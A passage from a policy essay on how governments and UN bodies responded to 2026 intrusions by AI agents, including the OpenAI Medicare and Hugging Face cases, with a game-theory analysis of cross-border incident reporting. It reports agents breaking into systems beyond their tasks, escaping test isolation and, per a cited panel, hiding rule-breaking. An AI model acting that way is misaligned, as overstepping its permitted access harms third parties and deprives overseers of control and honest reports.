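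As with SB 53, the reports go to authorities that the legislators control. A European report could have warned Australia only if someone in Brussels had chosen to pass it on.

### What governments did afterwards

Australia responded much as the EU had to Grok, by planning domestic laws after a foreign company's failure. The government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) wrote up. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI constructive after the first contact, but judged the timing and method of its disclosure inadequate. It also criticised Australia's own procedures for cyber incidents, which were well tested against malicious attacks but not designed for an event like this one.

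On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced its plans. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models.

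The review also suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The offence addresses a difficulty with hacking laws, which generally punish a person who meant to get in. That person is hard to find when the agent's instructions were to research medical spending. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

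None of this is law yet. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review contains no reporting rule and no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The EU acted faster after Grok partly because a suitable bill with a deadline was already going through Parliament. In Australia, the new duties could be added to the national AI standards already in preparation, but the government had no deadline for finishing those standards.

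It is also unclear how Australia would enforce such a law against a company in San Francisco. The review seems to address this by calling on the government to keep encouraging the leading AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, because this would "maximise leverage". OpenAI has promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response taskforce. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

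In the United States, the White House reached an agreement with the heads of AI companies in September, but it is not a statute. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, other developers will have a reason to isolate their tests properly, which would benefit foreign victims. But a judgment would not oblige OpenAI to warn a foreign government about the next intrusion.

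OpenAI's own commitments come closest to covering foreign victims. In September it promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. It also offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI systems. It has notified more than 100 organisations, which suggests that its practice has improved. But OpenAI can change its policy at any time, and it alone decides what counts as an incident, which mattered a great deal in the wiki case.

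### Security lapse or a new kind of risk

People disagree about what the intrusions revealed, and what governments should ask for depends partly on who is right. Ortutay reports that critics of the industry blame many of the intrusions on ordinary security lapses by the companies. In The National, one critic compares OpenAI to a chemical company whose product ate through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood. He says the public would demand stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemistry.

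This view explains the Anthropic and Meta cases well. Anthropic's models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The scenario was fictional, and the models did more or less what the testers had asked, but they broke into real organisations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet. Better isolation would have prevented such cases, and it requires no new theory of AI.

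The Medicare case is harder to explain in this way. That agent had an ordinary research task, and nobody had told it to break into anything. When it failed to get the data it was looking for from one agency, it broke into the website of another. Sandboxing it is not an obvious remedy either, because an agent that researches public spending needs the web. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at least in a hacking test, but no tester had asked hundreds of them to organise themselves on a message board.

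PM&C's officials lean towards the second view. They expect advanced systems to remain difficult to predict, monitor and control, and they expect more incidents. OpenAI also speaks of "a new kind of cyber incident", though the company stands to benefit from that description. Kwon cited the novelty of the situation to explain the long delay in telling anyone.

Kwon also said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and this seems right. A moderately skilled human could probably have done the same. But an intrusion can now happen without anyone intending it, during unrelated work, and among so many runs that the developer overlooks it for weeks. Lax monitoring at OpenAI made that worse, so the two views are compatible. In *Out of Bounds*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in the leading AI companies' security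 practices and in how governments oversee those companies.

Services Australia handled OpenAI's email as a software vulnerability report, which it resembled, and its technical staff spent several days checking whether the flaw was real. PM&C officials concluded that uncertainty about how novel the incident was kept the Australian government from considering its wider implications early on.

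## What international bodies did after the intrusions

While Australian officials were still working out what kind of event they were dealing with, the United Nations was preparing to discuss AI agents at the highest level. It had two new bodies that could help. One was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, which opened with a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting was slightly too early to address the intrusions. The Medicare intrusion had happened less than three weeks before, but the Australian government did not yet know about it, and OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face was still two weeks away. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), so governments responded to the intrusions elsewhere, mostly between 21 September and 25 November.

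### The scientific panel's brief

The other new body was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September.

Researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control over AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been missing. It was more worried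 about how companies train agents, because present methods can produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel therefore partly agreed both with those who saw the intrusions as security lapses and with those who saw them as a new kind of risk. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

The panel's best argument for an international layer, made on its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Services Australia saw one intrusion and treated it as a software flaw. With a shared record of incidents, its staff might have identified it correctly.

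But the panel cannot create such a record. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the brief makes no recommendations. It describes how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks, and governments can choose whether to adopt those methods. The panel also relied on statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. A panel that relies on others' disclosures will usually learn of an incident only after a company has decided to talk about it. The Medicare intrusion became public two days after the brief.

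Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical failure of the model, and neglects corporate liability, an established remedy. The press release puts the neglected cybersecurity first, so the panel did not overlook the company's part. But the emphasis affects what governments should ask for. If companies are simply careless, the developer state can address much of the problem by making them pay for the damage. If ordinary training produces agents that evade control, careful companies will have incidents too, and governments have more reason to develop shared tests.

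### The Security Council meeting

AI was already a major topic at the General Assembly's annual debate that week. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements mentioned it, up from 5 four years earlier. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres asked in the same debate for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

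The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, attributes to an initiative by France, the Council's president that month. Bengio and three chief executives addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what they wanted, and all four had requests about incidents:

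- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new vulnerabilities and threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that are significant to global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

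Several of these would be agreed duties, the third level of coordination, if governments adopted them. Company heads asked for them, though asking commits them to little when no agreement is near. Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) notes that while the Council met, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was elsewhere in New York telling reporters about the Medicare intrusion. Altman recommended rapid reporting on the same day the public learned that his company had taken twelve weeks to report an intrusion.

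The governments disagreed much more than the four speakers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, did not want international talks on AI to "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight.

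The disagreement over AI rules in the Security Council went beyond China's support for them and the United States' resistance. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on controls for itself, with any dialogue based on consensus. France went furthest, urging countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. The meeting was a briefing and produced only speeches. The United States and Russia can both veto a Council resolution, so the Council looks very unlikely to make a binding decision on AI incidents.

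Delangue gave the Council an example of how much countries already depend on each other's AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked, his company used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

### The US-China incident channel

Two days later, the United States did agree to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but only with China and outside the UN. President Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September. Officials had prepared for the agreement during trade consultations in New York, where they held talks on AI that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. The two teams discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

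On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. It also announced a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, which it named the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next round due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026)). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment.

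China's foreign ministry published its own account the next day. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), describes it as a single page with few details. Both governments confirmed that they will set up a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Their joint confirmation matters because a government can more easily neglect a commitment that only the other side has mentioned. In the same talks, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

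The public statements leave out most of what an official would need in order to use the channel:

- **Which incidents count.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later spoke of "serious" ones. He did not say whether that includes a near miss, or an intrusion like the Medicare one, which did little damage.
- **Who runs it.** The announcements name no office on either side. Bessent's prominence suggests that economic officials may have a large part in it, but a warning about an agent inside a power company's network would need to reach cyber specialists quickly.
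- **How fast each side must answer.** There is no deadline for sending a warning or for replying to one.
- **What happens next.** Neither government has promised to investigate, share logs or shut a system down after an alert.

Bessent gave a few more details on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he described a channel for rapid warnings and said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert had still not been made public. The November talks had not taken place by the 17th, and it is unclear whether they happened later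 that month or what they produced if they did.

Trump and Xi had planned two more meetings where they could settle such details, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

### Barbados and the committee vote

On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to establish by 2027 a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). He had made a similar request in September, but without a deadline. The Secretary-General has no power to impose such a framework on member states.

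The next day he took the request to the Security Council, which was holding an open debate on conflict and technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Verification with independent oversight could reach the fourth level of coordination if breaking the rules also had consequences.

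On 25 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) bases its account on the UN press release announcing the result, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade".

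Russia had introduced the draft. It would confirm the UN as a forum where governments discuss what civilian AI can do for development, and it also deals with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. That sounds harmless, and the opponents included governments that favour regulating AI. Their reasons varied:

| Government | Vote or position | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Objected | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
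| European Union, through Ireland | Objected | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive discussions there |
| United Kingdom | Objected | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue |
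| Mexico | In favour | It asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Cuba | Spoke for developing countries | They needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. Russia answered that the draft did not duplicate any existing process.

Much of the disagreement was about procedure and who would shape the UN's next discussions, and not all of the 57 votes against reflected opposition to international rules for AI. The EU has the most extensive AI law of any jurisdiction that took part in the debate, and Australia was planning mandatory reporting after its own experience with OpenAI. The disagreement is still discouraging, because governments will find it harder to agree on duties if they cannot agree on how to discuss AI.

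Even a unanimous vote would have made little difference to an affected state. The draft concerns the use of AI in development and, as reported, would not require anyone to report an incident. The full General Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December, and its resolutions on such subjects are recommendations.

### How much the channel adds

The table below places the main events on the four levels of coordination.

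| Date (2026) | Event | What it produced | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 July | First Global Dialogue | A forum for all member states | 1. Talks | United Nations |
| 21 September | Scientific panel's brief | Shared evidence without recommendations | 1. Talks | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | Proposals for incident reporting | 1. Talks | Xinhua |
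| 25 September | US-China summit | A promised channel and a dialogue | 2. A contact channel, once it works | Fortune |
| 23 November | Barbados summit | A request for a framework by 2027 | 1. Talks | The Brussels Times |
| 24 November | Security Council open debate | A request for common baselines and verification | 1. Talks | Xinhua |
| 25 November | Second Committee vote | A contested draft resolution | 1. Talks | EconoTimes |

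Even the second level is a generous rating for the channel, because by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would run it. They may have exchanged names privately, which would be enough for the channel to work.

One reason to take the channel seriously is that the United States and China both agreed to it. They are the two leading AI powers, so together they are the developer states for most of the systems that could cause a serious incident. Trump accepted the channel three days after he rejected a "globalist scheme", which suggests that his government objects to global institutions but not to all coordination. The channel may therefore be easier to extend than anything at the UN.

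A channel can also be useful without imposing any duties. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a Chinese ministry. The ministry's staff could mistake this for an attack by the American government. Washington would have a strong reason to call Beijing before anyone there decided how to retaliate, and Beijing would want to be able to do the same if the roles were reversed. Self-interest would lead either government to call without a rule requiring it, but the call would only help if someone answered.

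*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended, argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability more durable. Both arguments depend on regular dialogue. Officials would learn whom to call and how the other side reacts to bad news by meeting every few months, but not from a summit statement alone.

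The argument that the channel changes nothing is clearest in the case of Australia, which is not a party to it. If the channel had been working in June, it would not have shortened the 97 days between the Medicare intrusion and its publication, and the owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over would not have heard any sooner. States other than the United States and China benefit only if one of those two decides to pass on a warning.

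The US government may also have little to report. It can use a hotline to warn another government only about incidents it knows of, and California does not have to pass the reports it receives on to Washington. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decided how, when and what to report after such breakouts. Until a company reports an emergency, its staff may be the only people who know about it.

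Delay is another weakness. According to EconoTimes, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the Security Council in November that the median time from discovering a security flaw to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. A warning about an agent that has found such a flaw would have to arrive within hours to be of much use, but a channel without deadlines lets either side wait for weeks.

The international response was therefore almost, but not quite, "empty". Governments talked about AI far more than ever before, heard specific proposals and gained a shared body of evidence. The only channel promised is between Washington and Beijing, and it is a real beginning for handling a crisis between them if they staff it. None of the measures in the table obliges a government to tell another about an incident or provides for checks on whether it does. By the end of November, more governments knew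 that an American company's agent could harm someone in a third country, but nothing else had changed for this more ordinary case.

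## Why governments act at home and not together

The EU banned nudification apps within a year of the Grok scandal, and Australia is preparing an AI safety law because of the Medicare intrusion. Neither obtained a promise from the United States, the developer state in both cases. Incentives can explain this without ill will. A government bears the burden of regulating AI no matter whom it protects, but it gets the benefits, including votes, mainly when it protects its own residents.

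### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two states, East and West, each have AI companies whose agents sometimes break into computers in the other. Each state considers a duty to make its companies monitor their agents and warn foreign victims quickly. To use illustrative numbers, the duty places a burden of 3 on the state that adopts it, counting money, embarrassment and angry companies. It brings that state a benefit of 1, since better monitoring also protects some people at home, and brings the other state a benefit of 6.

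If both states comply, each gives up 3, saves 1 through its own efforts and gains 6 from the other's, for a net gain of 4. If only West complies, West has a net loss of 2, while East gains 6 and gives up nothing.

| | East complies | East defects |
|---|---|---|
| **West complies** | West 4, East 4 | West −2, East 6 |
| **West defects** | West 6, East −2 | West 0, East 0 |

If East complies, West gets 4 by complying and 6 by defecting. If East defects, West gets −2 by complying and 0 by defecting. West therefore gains 2 by defecting whatever East does, and the same is true for East. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both defect and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had complied.

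The dilemma disappears if a state gains more from performing a duty than it gives up. A hotline is cheap and also helps the state that calls, which may be why the United States and China promised one in September 2026 but accepted no duties. For the same reason, a state may regulate some cross-border dangers without being asked. If monitoring saved West 4 instead of 1, West would do it alone.

### Why breaches have to be visible

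States deal with each other year after year, so each can make its compliance depend on the other's. Suppose both start by complying, and each stops for good if the other defects. A state that defects then gets 6 that year and nothing afterwards, while a state that keeps complying gets 4 every year.

The better choice depends on how much a government cares about the future. If it values each year half as much as the one before, complying is worth 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, which totals 8, more than the 6 from defecting. If it values each year only a quarter as much as the one before, complying is worth about 5.3, and defecting is better. In general, when next year is worth a fraction *d* of this year, complying is worth 4/(1 − *d*), which is at least 6 when *d* is one third or more. Most governments probably value the future that much, even when an election is near.

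But a state can punish only the breaches it sees. Suppose that each year West has a probability *p* of noticing that East is cheating, and cannot tell from its own losses. East may then get away with it for years, and the *d* needed to keep East from cheating rises to 1/(1 + 2*p*). This is one third if West always notices, as before, one half if it notices half the time, and five sixths if it notices one year in ten. If West never notices, no amount of patience is enough. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI, so low values of *p* are the realistic ones for AI.

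Even when each state can see everything the other does, repeated interaction only makes cooperation possible. Two states that have always defected can keep defecting indefinitely, because whichever complies first loses 2.

The threat also works only if both sides have something to withhold. Australia has no leading AI developer, so it cannot threaten to stop restraining one. In the example's terms, the United States would lose 2 on balance by protecting Australia and get nothing in return. The two could still make a deal if Australia offered something else worth between 2 and 6, such as a trade concession. But China has agents that could break into American computers, which may be one reason it got a channel and Australia did not.

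### What makes it harder in practice

The example assumes that neither state minds the other doing well, but rivals do. Suppose East and West each count half of the other's gain as their own loss. Mutual compliance is then worth 2 to each, and a successful breach is worth 7. The fraction needed to sustain cooperation rises from one third to five sevenths. If each counts all of the other's gain as a loss, mutual compliance is worth nothing to either.

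*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the United States and China as treating AI as essential to geopolitical dominance. Washington has no reason to bind its companies through an agreement when it can regulate them at home. Beijing cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights and training processes to outsiders. The report concluded in March that the rivalry had stalled talks. The incident channel that both governments agreed to six months later suggests that this conclusion was too pessimistic about cooperation that requires little of either government, but neither has accepted inspections.

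Secrecy makes breaches harder to detect. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. The companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret, and security reasons if it concerns a weakness that somebody could exploit. Governments have limited means of checking. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, less than a major AI company spends in a week by the report's estimate.

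A state may see the harm but be unable to prove that anyone broke a promise. When an AI agent gets into a hospital's network, the developer may have trained it badly, a customer may have given it a reckless instruction, or the hospital may have ignored a security update for months. Often all three are true, and the developer state can emphasise the mistakes of the customer and the hospital. Without an investigator both states trust, the two states will argue about the cause instead of enforcing the duty.

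Governments also lack officials who could run such an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing advanced models, but companies submit their models voluntarily and the centre cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The security agencies have much more power but are not set up to judge how a model behaves. China has several ministries with a stake in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

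The two countries have already lost one channel because of this. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House aides ran the talks and no technical agency had a reason to continue them. A new president might have dropped the dialogue anyway, but its end is still a warning for the channel of September 2026.

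### Two lists of conditions

A crisis could change these calculations by showing a government that its own people are in more danger than it thought, or by making it embarrassing to refuse a neighbour's request. Two published lists give conditions under which a crisis leads to international rules, but both are best treated as hypotheses.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect lasting rules to be most likely after an event that has four features:

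- The problem is clear and undeniable, for example because people have died or infrastructure has failed.
- It hurts all major powers equally, so that none can blame another or see an advantage in it.
- It happens in a field where technical experts already have standing, such as finance or cyber security.
- That field already has institutions or other ways for countries to coordinate.

The other list, from the review of past crises that applied Kingdon's policy windows to AI, has five conditions: a capable institution already in place, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready-to-use solution.

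The lists have similar conditions on clarity and institutions but differ on harm. One requires harm to fall equally on the major powers, while the other only requires it to cross borders, which is much easier to satisfy. The condition about aligned interests is also close to circular, because governments with aligned interests can be expected to agree. The difficult part is predicting when a crisis will align them.

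Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, which later sections cover, are the usual examples of successful international action after a crisis. WannaCry and COVID-19 are more useful here because both crossed dozens of borders but led to much less joint action.

### WannaCry

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. It hit about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service, and the health service had to cancel appointments and procedures. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost at £92 million for the health service and around $8 billion worldwide. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Investigators later linked the attack to a North Korean group.

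After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises. The attack led to very little internationally because, according to the report, no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. The report credits WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack critical infrastructure such as hospitals. But its notes date the relevant UN norms, which are not binding, to as early as 2015, so the 2017 attack can at most have reinforced them.

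This outcome fits both lists. The harm was obvious and global, and people trusted the technical experts, but no international body existed to make rules in response to the alarm.

The incentive example also suggests that a ready solution may make an international agreement less likely if a country can apply it alone. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A hospital that installs an update protects itself, so each government could deal with most of the problem at home. The list that includes ready solutions doesn't distinguish between those a country can apply alone and those that require other countries to take part. Britain needed only one thing from another state, which was for North Korea to restrain its hackers, and a conference of affected countries was unlikely to achieve that.

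### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 suggests that severe harm and an existing institution are not enough to produce strong international rules quickly. Estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. When the pandemic began, the World Health Organization (WHO) had existed for decades, almost every country was a member, and its International Health Regulations were already binding.

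Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as the example to avoid. Governments disputed where the virus came from, people came to see scientific advice as partisan, and the WHO could not enforce anything. Countries also competed for vaccines. Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham (2026) report in *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime* that by mid-2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had administered 75% of all doses, while low-income countries had administered 0.5%.

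Member states adopted substantial amendments to the health regulations in 2024, so the Chatham House report overstates its case when it says that the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture. *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) explains that the amendments became binding on 19 September 2025 for every member that had not rejected them or entered a reservation. Countries must now build and maintain the capacity to provide health services and products in an emergency. These requirements reach the third level of coordination, agreed duties, but not the fourth, because the WHO still cannot enforce them.

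*Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) records that the United States started the process that led to the amendments. The United States then rejected them. Most other countries were bound anyway, because under the regulations a government accepted amendments unless it opted out.

By contrast, the Pandemic Agreement, a new treaty, binds only countries that ratify it, and it enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. After more than three years of negotiations, a committee of the World Health Assembly approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025 (PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025)). The text leaves little room to object on grounds of sovereignty, since it denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or changes to national law.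 But as of November 2026, countries still could not sign it.

An unfinished annex was holding up the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Under the annex, countries with an outbreak would quickly share samples of the pathogen and its genetic data. In exchange, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests, as they make them, for distribution according to need.

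Both halves of this exchange resemble the duty in the example. A country that reports a dangerous new virus may suffer travel bans, while the benefit goes mostly to others. A country that exports vaccines during a pandemic helps foreigners while its own voters wait. The breach in 2021 was also visible. Poorer countries saw who got the vaccines and now refuse to promise samples without a guaranteed return. Algeria, speaking for African countries at the talks in November 2026, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Richer countries want fast, unhindered access to samples and few obligations on their drug industries. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues found that neither side had moved much in four years.

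Meanwhile, the United States has made separate agreements with 24 countries in Africa and Latin America. These countries will share samples and data in exchange for an estimated $20 billion in health funding over five years. Moon (2026) warns in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* that companies and other governments could get the data from the United States without giving anything back under the treaty. These agreements are the kind of side payment that Australia would need to offer in the earlier example, and they can undermine a common rule even though both sides gain.

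American hostility had mixed effects. According to UN Geneva (2025), the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the Assembly that the United States would not participate. Yet Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the treaty talks, said the American withdrawal from the WHO had spurred the other countries to agree (Health Policy Watch's *Mistrust, Trump and Multilateralism*). She also described mistrust so deep that delegates sometimes suspected a proposal because of who had made it.

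Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. They now hope to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be more than seven years after the WHO declared an emergency, and 60 countries would still have to ratify the treaty.

The table compares the two crises with the combined conditions.

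| Condition | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear problem and cause | Yes | Clear harm, disputed origin |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes |
| Equal harm to the major powers | Unclear | No |
| Trusted experts | Yes | Only in part |
| Capable international institution | No | An institution without enforcement powers |
| Aligned interests | No | No |
| Solution ready to use | Yes, but at national level | Partly |
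| International result | Non-binding norms, mostly older than the attack | Binding amendments for most countries, and a treaty not yet open for signature |

COVID-19 met fewer of the conditions clearly, but it led to more international law. The WHO, though weak, probably explains much of this, because it had regulations to amend, a procedure for amending them and an annual assembly to vote on the changes. Cyber security had no comparable institution in 2017, and neither does AI now.

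### How much a few cases can prove

The Chatham House report based its list on WannaCry, COVID-19 and the 2008 crisis, so WannaCry and COVID-19 are not independent tests of that list. The report chose the three cases for their variety and studied them through existing literature and expert interviews. The other list draws on a somewhat wider set of cases that includes the hole in the ozone layer, but it also relies on COVID-19 and Chernobyl, so the overlap between the two lists is weaker confirmation than it appears.

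Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but each list rests on only a handful of cases, so many different lists would fit equally well. Anyone who scores a condition also knows the outcome. Since the WHO failed to control the pandemic, it is easy to call it a weak institution. If it had succeeded, the same organisation might have counted as proof that institutions matter.

Well-known crises are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember Chernobyl partly because treaties followed it, and they forget accidents that changed nothing. Governments have also made important agreements, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, without a disaster to prompt them.

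Both lists imply that few binding international rules would follow the OpenAI intrusions, which did modest damage in a field with no established institution. Few did, but this is weak evidence for the lists because governments rarely sign a treaty in any given year. The lists are still useful for preparing for a crisis. Setting up an institution and drafting some rules beforehand takes few resources and would probably help even if the lists are wrong about the rest.

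### Could domestic law be enough?

Perhaps governments do not need to act together. The companies that build the most advanced models are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. If those two governments regulate them well, the rest of the world is safer without negotiating anything. Domestic law also does not have to wait for 60 countries to ratify it, and it is enforced through inspectors, courts and fines, which international bodies seldom have.

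A government acting alone can move very fast. In June 2026, US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department had used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, over fears that adversaries could get around its safeguards. No existing international body could have done anything similar.

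If Washington does nothing, other legislators can act. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that US states should protect their citizens unless Congress does, and California has authority over several of the leading companies. The EU can fine foreign companies that sell to Europeans. Companies often prefer to maintain one version of a product, so a rule in one large market can protect people in many others, as happened with some of X's restrictions on Grok. A treaty might even be worse than these laws. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that consensus-based UN talks tend towards the lowest common denominator.

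When a company sells a defective product everywhere, the developer's home country has a reason to act because its own residents use the product too, and large markets have leverage over the seller. For this kind of harm, an international agreement may add little beyond information sharing.

It is much weaker when all the victims are abroad. California's reporting law did not help Australia after the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI had no product to withdraw because the agent was internal.

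The American shutdown in June also affected users abroad, who lost the models because the US government was worried about US security. Their governments had no say in the decision. A hospital in another country that depended on one of those models would have had to manage without it for 18 days. Asia Society suggests that the order may push governments and companies abroad to consider open Chinese models, which an American order cannot switch off. But if such a model turned out to be dangerous, the country where it was developed could not recall it either.

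European law reaches further than most, but the "Brussels effect" its supporters hoped for, in which EU standards spread around the world, had yet to appear in AI when Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026. Many countries that might have copied the EU had turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. Companies can also comply country by country, as X did with newly generated images.

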